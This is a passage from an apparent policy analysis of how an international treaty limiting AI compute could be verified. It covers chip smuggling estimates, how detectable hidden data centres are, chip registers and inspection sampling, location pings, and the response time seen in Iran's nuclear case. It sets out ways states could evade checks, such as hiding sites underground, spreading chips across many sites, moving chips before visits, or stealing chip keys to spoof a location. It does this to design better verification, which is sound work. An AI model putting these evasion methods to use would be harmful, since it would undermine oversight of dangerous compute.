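The trend is an average, and a given upgrade may bring less. Colossus 2 has 1.11 million H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts of IT power, or about 1,170 per megawatt. That is only about one and a half times the ratio for H100s, which Nvidia released in 2022. If efficiency grew 1.3-fold a year, replacing every chip after three years would multiply a site's compute by about 2.2.

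Epoch AI's projection for Omaha combines construction with more efficient chips. By the third quarter of 2028, it expects the site's IT power to rise 1.7-fold, from 237 to 395 megawatts, and its compute 4.5-fold, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents. If Google kept all its present chips, the new ones would have to provide more than five times as much compute per megawatt as the present ones. Much of the projected growth in compute therefore probably comes from replacing chips in existing halls.

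Someone watching from above would see new cooling equipment for the extra 158 megawatts but could easily miss the chip replacements, because the building would keep its shape, draw about the same power and give off about the same heat. Some of the newest chips need liquid cooling, so the owner may have to alter the cooling equipment, and a hall could go cold for a few weeks while crews work in it. But maintenance can produce the same signs, and neither sign shows how much compute the site gained.

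A limit in megawatts wouldn't cover growth from replacing chips with more efficient ones either. Even if an agency enforced the limit perfectly at every site, total compute could grow fourfold in three years. To detect replacement, the agency would need to know who is buying chips or send someone inside to count them.

### Chips that leave the records

Chip sales are easier to follow than most trade because so few companies make the chips. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced worldwide to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the rest belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown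 buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't necessarily reveal where they are.

The best evidence on deliberately diverted chips concerns smuggling to China, which the United States has barred from buying the most advanced chips since October 2022. In an early estimate for 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of smuggled chips between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025).

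Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) updates this with two separate estimates. One starts from indictments and news reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and the other from the number of dealers in China and their sales. Every smuggled chip leaves one market and enters the other, so the results should roughly agree. The first gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, and the second gives 700,000. Combined, they give a median of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is about a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

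The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them were true, the total would be about 375,000 if investigators had caught 80 per cent of the trade, and about 3 million if they had caught 10 per cent. Epoch's researchers consider any detection rate between those two plausible, with a median of 25 per cent. They also discount the allegations because courts haven't tested most of them.

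Comparing two sets of records can expose a gap. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the chips or show where they are.

Buyers of smuggled chips evaded American controls, but selling such chips isn't illegal in China. The Chinese government may know where many of them are, so they aren't necessarily in secret data centres. The figures are still relevant to a future treaty because they show how much hardware can move without the exporting country noticing in time. At 5,000 per site, 660,000 H100s would fill 132 sites.

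### Undeclared sites

An undeclared site is one that a party hasn't reported even though an agreement requires it to. How easily others can find it depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the outward signs at three scales, assuming about one kilowatt per H100.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible outside | Chance of finding it if nobody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
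| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd for a building of 2,000 square metres | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small units beside a 12-metre container | Very low |

The drop in detectability below 10 megawatts agrees with a test by Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their boundary rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. However, as chips become more efficient, more computing power fits below the boundary. After three years of 1.6-fold annual improvement, a 10-megawatt building would hold the equivalent of about 41,000 of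 today's chips instead of 10,000.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could hide a site by building underground, releasing the heat into a large body of water, or putting the chips inside a power plant, where their consumption would be harder to notice. It could also hide the site among ordinary industrial loads. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines all draw steady power day and night, as data centres do. American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts and up to 500 megawatts at a single site. Scher and Thiergart add that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more.

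Spreading chips across many sites may be simpler than any of these. A group of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and twenty such groups would hold as many chips as a 100,000-chip campus. Scher and Thiergart think a government that already had the chips could probably hide each group. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret buildings, especially since more than 80 per cent of data centre power served other kinds of computing when they wrote.

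However, spreading a project over many sites to make it harder to see from above can also make it harder to keep secret. Twenty sites need twenty sets of builders, technicians and guards, any of whom might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that very dispersed networks would probably involve many accomplices, and so expects methods that rely on people to remain effective. Paying informants well has a precedent. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, an American investment firm that paid $415 million to settle the case in 2016.

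Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an outsider can't rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it, although the larger site would be difficult to hide.

### How likely a secret project is to be found

The most specific published estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes the United States and China agreeing to limit AI and check each other's compliance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most are in huge data centres and the chipmakers' customer records would lead to the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan, say that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large sites that governments could declare.

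These figures are much higher than Epoch AI's own coverage of 46 per cent. The main reason is probably that two cooperating governments could demand Nvidia's sales records, which Epoch's researchers can't do.

In the scenario, China might also prepare by diverting chips for a year before the deal. In a passage that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute this way without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80 per cent range assumes that American officials enforce the rules competently. By Epoch's median estimate, smugglers had already taken about 3 per cent of the world's compute to China by the end of 2025, which is above that range. The comparison is imperfect, because the scenario has stricter controls and investigators have since learned of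 many of the smuggled chips. But it suggests that the group's figures depend heavily on enforcement that doesn't yet exist.

Even a small percentage could be a lot of computing power. The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the secret project before any chance of detection, which is more than Colossus 2 has now. The group thinks the project would probably still lose, because it would be tiny beside the legal industry of that time.

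The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project both stays undetected and advances fast enough to win at under 10 per cent. The chance of staying undetected could be much higher than that. For example, a project with a 40 per cent chance of staying hidden and an independent 20 per cent chance of advancing fast enough would have an 8 per cent chance of doing both. The low combined figure could reassure a government that mainly feared losing a race, but a government that feared any unsupervised training of a dangerous model would care more about the 40 per cent. The group's members disagreed about covert projects and say they remain very uncertain.

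### Five sites among a thousand

Because undeclared sites would be rare, even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms. As an illustration, suppose that 5 of 1,000 candidate buildings are undeclared AI sites. An agency has a method that flags 90 per cent of the real ones and 5 per cent of the others. It would flag

0.90 × 5 + 0.05 × 995 = 4.5 + 49.75 ≈ 54

buildings, of which only about 8 per cent would be AI sites. An agency that treated each alert as proof of cheating would be wrong eleven times out of twelve.

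Now suppose it has a second method with the same error rates and acts only when both flag a building. If their mistakes are independent, the second method will confirm 5 per cent of the 50 or so false alarms and 90 per cent of the correct ones.

| Rule for raising an alert | AI sites flagged | Ordinary buildings flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign only | 4.5 | 49.8 | 8% |
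| Both signs, with independent errors | 4.1 | 2.5 | 62% |
| Both signs, when half the false alarms repeat | 4.1 | 24.9 | 14% |
| Either sign | 5.0 | 97.0 | 5% |

Requiring a second sign is very useful if that sign is independent of the first and few real sites lack it. It is much less useful if both methods make the same mistakes. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, draws a lot of steady power, needs large cooling equipment and gives off heat, so three methods could all flag it for the same reason. Records of AI chip purchases would be a better second sign, because a mine or a paper mill has little reason to buy AI chips. But a secret project could buy its chips through a shell company, and an agency that required both signs would then miss it.

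The number of candidates also matters, and it grows quickly as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centres drawing at least one megawatt. If 5 of 30,000 buildings were undeclared sites, the first method would raise about 1,500 alerts, of which 0.3 per cent would be correct. Requiring two independent signs would cut the alerts to about 79, of which 4 would be correct. These alerts would still be a poor basis for an accusation, but an agency could examine each building more closely.

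## Declarations, chip accounting and inspections

An agency that starts from a suspicious building has to work out what is inside it. If an agreement requires its parties to declare their sites and chips, inspectors can concentrate on checking whether those declarations are true. Any undeclared building full of AI chips is then a violation, even if the chips are idle.

No government runs such a system for AI yet. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues listed ten methods such a system could use, from satellite images to chips that report their own misuse, and three longer studies describe in more detail how to combine such methods. Their proposals, and older practice with nuclear and chemical weapons, suggest a cycle with five steps.

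| Step | Who supplies the data | Who checks it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline declaration | Owners, through their government | Other parties, using chipmakers' sales records | A party leaves chips out from the start |
| Advance notice of construction | Builders and electricity companies | Inspectors with the plans, and satellites | The builder describes only the first phase |
| Chip register | Chipmakers, sellers and owners | An agency that compares both ends of each sale | Someone copies identifiers or sells chips off the books |
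| Inspection | Inspectors, from what they count | Experts from both sides | The owner moves chips before the visit |
| Reconciliation | The register and the inspection reports | A joint technical body | Analysts dismiss each small gap as an error |

Mistakes in the baseline are the hardest to correct later. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit each declared site, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. This works for declared chips, but the later steps only measure changes from the baseline. A party that hid 10,000 chips before the first declaration could therefore present accounts that balance for years.

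Advance notice is necessary because lists go out of date quickly. MIRI's draft treaty would update them every 90 days, but a site growing as fast as Stargate Abilene did in late 2025 could add about 120,000 H100-equivalents between updates. A useful notice would give the planned final size as well as the phase under construction. Otherwise, a builder could accurately report each building without ever disclosing the plan for the whole campus.

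The register can start at the factory. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits. The seller and the buyer would then each report every sale, so a chip that was reported as sold but not as bought would stand out.

The register has to record deliveries, because a licence to buy chips may never lead to a shipment. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to records released that month, the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then. Counting those licences as deliveries would have added more chips to China's total than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total number smuggled there by the end of 2025.

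Wasil and colleagues describe three inspection arrangements with precedents in arms control. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 structured visits a year to count specific weapons. The earlier START I also kept inspectors at certain facilities continuously. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can make challenge inspections, which a member requests at short notice because it suspects cheating. At 18 visits a year, inspectors would take more than five years to cover the 96 AI sites on Epoch AI's list, so they would also need cameras or seals that show whether anyone has opened a room.

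### Checking a building against its plans

A chip count shows how much computing capacity a site has but not how much it could soon hold. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with a plant that has not yet received any uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore requires the plant's design and carries out design information verification, in which inspectors compare the drawings with the building during construction and again after alterations. They look for rooms or pipes that would let the operator divert material.

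The deadline for submitting a facility's design affects how much has been built by the time inspectors learn of it. Under the IAEA's original rule, a state could wait to submit the design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Since 1992 the agency has asked for preliminary designs as soon as a state decides to build. Iran announced in 2007 that it would go back to the older rule, and in September 2009 it told the agency about an enrichment plant at Fordow that was already under construction. A data-centre rule that applied only when chips arrived would have the same flaw, because the owner would already have finished most of the building.

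For a data centre, the design would include the floor plan, the power supply and cooling for each hall, and the network connections. Inspectors could walk through the site before the chips arrived, when it would hold few secrets. They would look for halls missing from the drawings and for power lines that lead elsewhere.

They would also calculate how many chips the site could run without further construction. This can be far more than the number installed. Humain's planned power connections, for example, could support forty times the computing it was buying. Spare power is lawful and often sensible, but it shortens breakout time.

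Inspectors would have to repeat the calculation whenever the owner refitted a hall, because newer chips do more computing with the same power. Design checks can expose a hidden room at a declared site, but they cannot help find an undeclared site.

### A monthly balance of chips

Reconciliation is ordinary stock-keeping:

opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock = unexplained difference

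A positive difference means chips are missing. A negative one means the site has chips that nobody recorded as arriving, which is a more direct sign of hidden growth there.

Suppose a site starts the month with 100,000 H100s. It receives 12,000 new chips, each four times as fast as an H100, and retires 10,000 H100s. Inspectors then count 101,800 chips, 200 fewer than expected, and find that all the missing chips are H100s.

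| Entry | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Receipts | 12,000 | 48,000 |
| Removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Closing stock | 101,800 | 137,800 |
| Unexplained difference | 200 | 200 |

The missing 200 chips need an explanation, but the declared growth is much larger. The site's computing capacity rose by 38 per cent while its number of chips rose by less than 2 per cent, and every new chip may be lawful. The register therefore has to record each chip's model, and someone has to track the closing stock from month to month even when the accounts balance.

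Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they come in whole units. In a processing plant, uranium can be a powder, a gas or a liquid, and some of it sticks to the pipes. Operators can only measure it with some error, so the measured amount rarely matches the records exactly. If each chip has its own identifier, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, inspectors can identify which ones are missing and ask to see them.

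Real accounts would still contain errors. Counting every chip at a large site each month is slow, shipping records arrive late, and faulty chips go back to the manufacturer. Removals are probably the easiest entries to falsify, since an owner can report a working chip as broken. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore keep a broken chip in the accounts until an official certified its destruction.

The gap of about 50,000 chips at Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, shows how much an incomplete account can leave unresolved. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that Nvidia "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed, which is under investigation over suspected smuggling, denies wrongdoing. In April 2026 a Malaysian landlord ended its contract with Megaspeed and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough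 to power roughly 50,000 H100s, to someone else. A shared register would have required Megaspeed to record where any chips in that building went, and investigators could have looked for them there.

### Small gaps that repeat

Suppose a site's monthly balance has a standard error of 200 chips, meaning that a gap of about that size is typical. Errors alone would then produce a shortfall of 200 or more in about one month in six, too often for a sensible agency to make an accusation over one.

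Now suppose someone really does remove 200 chips every month. After *n* months, 200 × *n* chips are missing. If the errors are independent from one month to the next, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the total grows only with the square root of *n*:

(200 × n) ÷ (200 × √n) = √n

| Months | Chips missing | Standard error of the total | Missing chips in standard errors | Chance that errors alone explain it |
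|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 800 | 400 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 9 | 1,800 | 600 | 3 | 0.13% |

If an agency assessed each month's chip accounts separately, it would see nine unremarkable gaps, but a running total would give it good reason to investigate after nine months. By then, 1,800 H100s would be missing. Running together for a year at 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

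The result depends on the kind of errors in the accounts. If a clerk forgets every month to record the chips sent away for repair, the running total will look just like theft. Errors in counting the stock matter less, because each month's closing stock is also the next month's opening stock. Only the first and last counts can distort the running total, since the ones in between cancel out. If most errors came from counting, a steady loss would show up sooner than in the table.

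A shortfall of three standard errors isn't proof either, because an agency that monitored 1,000 honest sites would expect one or two to show a shortfall at least that large by chance.

### How many servers to check

Counting every chip is unnecessary if inspectors choose which ones to look at. If a share *f* of the servers is irregular, and inspectors check *n* servers at random, the chance of finding at least one irregular server is

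1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For 300 servers and an irregular share of 1 per cent, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

| Irregular share | One sample of 300 | Ten fresh samples of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |

The size of the site hardly affects these figures, as long as the site is much larger than the sample. A site with 100,000 chips in servers of eight has 12,500 servers, so checking 300 means opening about one server in forty. But the smaller violation, 0.1 per cent, would involve about 100 chips. A hundred H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation could perform 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, which is above the training cap in MIRI's draft treaty. A single sample of 300 servers would be too small under a limit that strict.

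Inspectors must draw a new sample of 300 servers for each of the ten visits, because rechecking the same servers would add nothing unless somebody had changed them. They could get the same result by checking 3,000 servers in one visit. Ten monthly visits disturb the site less, but give a violator most of a year before the checks are complete.

The formula also holds only if inspectors recognise every irregular server they examine. If they noticed only half, the chance of catching the 1 per cent violation with 300 servers would fall from 95 to 78 per cent. Drawing the sample from the owner's list would be a worse mistake, because it could reveal a listed server with the wrong chips but never a server missing from the list. Inspectors should therefore pick positions in the building at random, using the floor plan they have already checked.

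Inspections can fail even with a perfect sample if owners know when auditors are coming. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that these owners can move incriminating equipment out first, and that nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason. Owners could also move chips between two sites to have them counted twice, so inspectors would sometimes need to visit several sites on the same day.

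### What the four designs count as ready

All this accounting concerns how many chips exist and where they are. Most of the literature is about how states could check what the chips are doing, which is much harder.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and others, proposes six layers of verification for rules on any use of thousands of chips for several months. One layer uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, one to intercept the data that chips exchange and the other to measure things such as their power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A complete version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, and the others would provide redundancy.

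According to the paper, the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but cheats will probably be able to get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The value of six layers depends on how independent they are. If three layers each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time. But a project with only a few loyal employees could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, so the real figure might be much lower.

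In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues start from more pessimistic assumptions: that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that rules may have to cover secret military work. They still think states could verify some agreements today, such as those to pool resources for a shared project or, within political limits, to transfer AI chips. In their view, states couldn't yet verify compliance with rules on the computations inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would need special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centres and a data centre that both sides had verified and trusted to analyse sensitive information without revealing it.

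Scher and Thiergart put more trust in physical access. They think inspectors could start counting chips immediately, and that better access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. They say most of the mechanisms they studied need years of research, but a secure processor attached to each AI chip could be an exception. It would record what the chip was doing and might destroy the chip if someone tampered with the enclosure. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

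Another of their ideas is for inspectors to limit how fast data can move in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. This would make some violations impractical, leaving less to monitor. The group could still answer users' questions, since text takes little bandwidth, but it couldn't exchange training results with other groups quickly enough to help train a large model. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the owner's code.

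| Design | Usable now | Needs new hardware or research |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Satellites, customs and financial records, informants; inspections if the state agrees | Location tracking and misuse reports from the chips |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip counts, cameras, interviews, whistleblowers | Secure location signals, monitoring processors, trusted data centres |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Some assurance from whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secure chips, network taps, power sensors |
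| Harack and colleagues | Checks on pooled resources and, within political limits, transferred chips | Checks on computations in data centres |

The clearest disagreement is about small sites. The RAND paper deliberately leaves small-scale computing alone, whereas the Oxford report assumes that inspectors will have to cover small data centres too. Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of looking for buildings. If distributed training keeps improving, leaving small sites alone, as the RAND paper does, would make a limit easy to evade. If it doesn't, the Oxford approach would require a lot of inspection for little gain.

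They also differ on how much states can learn without cooperation. National intelligence is one of the RAND paper's six layers. Harack and colleagues think spying can reveal the broad outline of a rival's investment in chips and power, but can't reliably reveal what its computers are doing.

These studies share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Miles Brundage contributed to both the RAND paper and the Oxford report, and Aaron Scher wrote the MIRI survey with Thiergart before contributing to the Oxford report. None of the four studies describes a trial of a whole system.

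A treaty that limited how many chips a country could install would mainly require counting them, which inspectors could begin doing with existing methods. The unfinished hardware is therefore less important for monitoring gradual growth, but a rule about training would require it.

Scher and Thiergart describe how a training rule might work through what they call compute accounting. The owner records every job, inspectors verify as many as they can, and the owner has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them, the remaining 720,000 would still allow about 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. That is equal to MIRI's training cap but only a hundredth of California's threshold, so the same monitoring could be adequate for the threshold but not for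 the cap.

### Location checks in 2026

The United States is developing the closest thing to a chip register, to stop advanced chips from reaching China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, and in early December congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

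*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a June version of the act, would give the Commerce Department a year to require some form of security mechanism for AI chips sent abroad. The department could accept audits at the customer's site, or statements from a reliable company that keeps the chips under its control. It could also require location checks by "ping", in which a chip answers a signal from a server at a known place.

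A ping can limit how far away a chip is because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, whatever answered is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel there and back. It therefore can't be in Beijing. Slow networks can only make a chip seem further away than it is.

The server also has to verify that the right chip answered, so each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of this key the main danger, because a smuggler who extracted it could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in China. They think chips would probably need better protection before states could rely on pings against a determined government.

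In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

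Nvidia's next move supports his account. On 30 November it said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates a chip's location from its own operating data and from network delays. Nvidia will also make physical checks after delivery. It has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

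Fleet Intelligence is getting a real trial, covering more than 100,000 chips so far. If the figure is close to 100,000, that is only about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. The customers who install it also have the least to hide, so the trial may show that location checks work on cooperative customers without showing how well they work against one who controls the machines and wants to deceive Nvidia.

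The June text has gaps that would matter more in a treaty. It lets Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but doesn't require it to. Rehman, who read the March version, wants that record to be compulsory because a later treaty could use it. The June text also lets Commerce make companies report chips that fail their checks, which the March version required it to do. Improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the act passed, and Commerce could waive the requirements. The text also rules out location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, which could make it difficult to add stronger protection for the keys.

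The act would not apply to chips inside the United States, where many of the world's largest AI sites are. This makes sense for a law against smuggling, but a treaty partner would want American chips checked too. The act can therefore test the technology, but not whether Americans would accept the same checks.

### Secrecy, cost and chips already sold

If a complete register were leaked or stolen, it would show attackers which buildings hold the most computing power. Iranian drones have hit several data centres in the past year. Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in on-chip checks that reveal only a general location. But an agency that knows only which country the chips are in can't balance the accounts of a particular site, and it could miss chips moving from a civilian campus to a military one nearby.

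Inspections also create opportunities for spying. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that an inspector who comes to count chips sees little else. Baker and colleagues add that verification could concentrate information and power in whoever runs it. They suggest covering only large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. These precautions seem reasonable, although exempting small-scale computing also makes evasion easier.

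The labour of counting is a weaker objection. If each server took ten minutes, one inspector could check 300 servers in 50 hours, and all 12,500 at a site with 100,000 chips in about 2,100 hours, roughly a year's work. Interrupting the chips would cost much more. By the Carnegie paper's estimate of revenue, a 100-megawatt site full of recent chips would lose more than $6 million for each day that an inspection shut it down, so owners would have good reason to prefer identifiers that inspectors can read while the servers run. Installing network taps and sensors could cost much more, and nobody has yet built the strongest versions at scale.

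Chips already in circulation are a harder problem. The June text would cover a chip abroad only if someone exported it again or transferred it within a country, so it would not cover a smuggled chip that stayed where it was. Jensen Huang accepted under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to a congressman cited in The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Software can reach some older chips, and Wasil and colleagues suggest retrofitting others or phasing them out, but smugglers will not submit their chips for either.

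Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million frontier chips may stay untraced, or about 5 per cent of those produced. If the number of registered chips tripled, the same million would be less than 2 per cent of the total. But neither that smaller share nor a register of new sales would show how many of the untraced chips one owner could bring together for a forbidden training run.

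## From detection to a response in time

Inspectors could count every chip correctly and still report a breach too late for anyone to prevent it. For a limit to hold, the authority behind it has to finish four tasks before the builder gets there:

time to detect + confirm + decide + act < time until the builder reaches the limit

Satellites and chip accounts shorten the first two tasks. The other two depend on law and politics, and Iran's nuclear programme suggests that they can account for most of the delay.

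### An illustrative eleven months

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a builder's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. An agency sets an alarm level somewhere below the limit. It needs three months to detect that the builder has passed that level, two to confirm it, and six to decide what to do and enforce the decision. The response therefore takes 11 months, and the time available is

months = 12 × ln(limit ÷ alarm level) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

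If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it doubles in about nine months. The agency needs 11 months to act, so an alarm at half the limit comes about two months too late. An alarm at a third of the limit gives the agency about 14 months. The highest alarm level that leaves enough time is 43 per cent of the limit.

| Yearly growth | Time from half the limit | Time from a third | Highest alarm level that works |
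|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 15.7 months | 24.8 months | 61% |
| 2.5-fold | 9.1 months | 14.4 months | 43% |
| 3.3-fold | 7.0 months | 11.0 months | 33% |

The last row uses the recent growth rate of the largest single site. At that pace, even the alarm at a third leaves no margin, so a fairly small forecasting error would eliminate the safety margin of an agency that had planned for 2.5-fold growth.

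The formula also assumes smooth growth, whereas real campuses grow in jumps. Under a limit of 400,000 H100-equivalents, Meta's Prometheus campus would have gone from less than a quarter of the limit to just over it between October 2025 and January 2026. The agency in the example needs three months just to notice such a change. An alarm based on installed chips is therefore unsafe for a large campus, and the agency would also have to count capacity under construction.

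### When the clock starts

An agency has more time to respond during construction than during chip installation. The next table compares the same 11-month response with documented times for AI data centres.

| Starting point | Time until the chips run | Time left after the response |
|---|---|---|
| Project approval in Germany | 42 months | 31 months |
| Project approval in the United States | 24 months | 13 months |
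| Project approval in the UAE | 22 months | 11 months |
| Start of Stargate Abilene's first phase | 13 months | 2 months |
| First chips at Abilene, until 100,000 were running | About 6 months | None (5 months late) |
| Sale of the chips | About 3 months | None (8 months late) |

An agency that starts responding when a site is approved can stop a typical project with time to spare, but one that waits for evidence from chips, which is better, will probably be too late. A campus that already has spare buildings and power belongs near the bottom of the table, even if its next expansion looks like a new project.

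The German figure shows that the permitting delays builders complain about also give governments warning time. A government that introduces fast-track reviews therefore has to shorten its own response time by about as much.

### Iran from 3.67 to 60 per cent

The best-documented case of inspectors watching a programme grow past agreed limits concerns uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors usually need uranium with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons need about 90 per cent.

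In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep only a small stock of it. Breakout time was the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The US Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* explains that the deal's limits kept this at a year or more for at least ten years, if Iran used only its declared plants. The deal did not mention a one-year minimum, but its negotiators had in effect set one through limits on machines and material.

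President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Exactly a year later, Iran announced that it would stop some of its measures under the deal, claiming that two paragraphs of the text gave it the right to do so (IAEA, 2021). The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes Iran as abandoning its commitments "on a step-by-step basis" from then until February 2021.

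| Date | Iran's step | What inspectors reported |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Announced that it would stop some measures | The announcement |
| February 2021 | Dropped all its commitments under the deal, including extra inspections | The checks they could no longer make |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60 per cent | The plan, then production |
| June 2022 | Removed the deal's cameras and other monitors | A gap in the records of centrifuges that they could never fill |
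| December 2024 | Fed more highly enriched uranium into machines at Fordow | Output at 60 per cent of over 34 kilograms a month there |
| May 2025 | Held 408.6 kilograms at 60 per cent | A rise of almost half in about three months |

Inspectors quickly detected the most important step, Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 percent. The IAEA's *Iran Plans to Enrich Uranium to 60 Percent* (2021) went to governments on 13 April. By 17 April inspectors had verified production at the Natanz plant, according to the IAEA's *Iran Begins Enriching Uranium to 60 Percent* (2021). The agency's next estimates, reported by Israel Hayom (2021), were that Iran had only 2.4 kilograms enriched to that level, although its total stock was already nearly 16 times the deal's limit.

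By 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, more than 180 times as much. In theory that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran*. At roughly 44 kilograms per bomb, the increase of 133.8 kilograms between the February and May reports (Fortune, 2025) was about three bombs' worth. The change at Fordow had raised output without a new plant, much as an owner can raise a data centre's compute by replacing its chips.

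Breakout time shrank accordingly. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), American intelligence agencies thought in 2025 that Iran could enrich enough uranium for more than a dozen weapons within weeks, although they did not think it was working on a weapon. Building a weapon would have taken an estimated three to six months.

Inspectors could no longer monitor centrifuge manufacturing or use the stronger inspection rules to visit undeclared sites, but they still checked the enrichment plants regularly and last visited Fordow on 10 June 2025. Governments had therefore known for years that the stockpile was growing fast.

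### Why the reports reversed nothing

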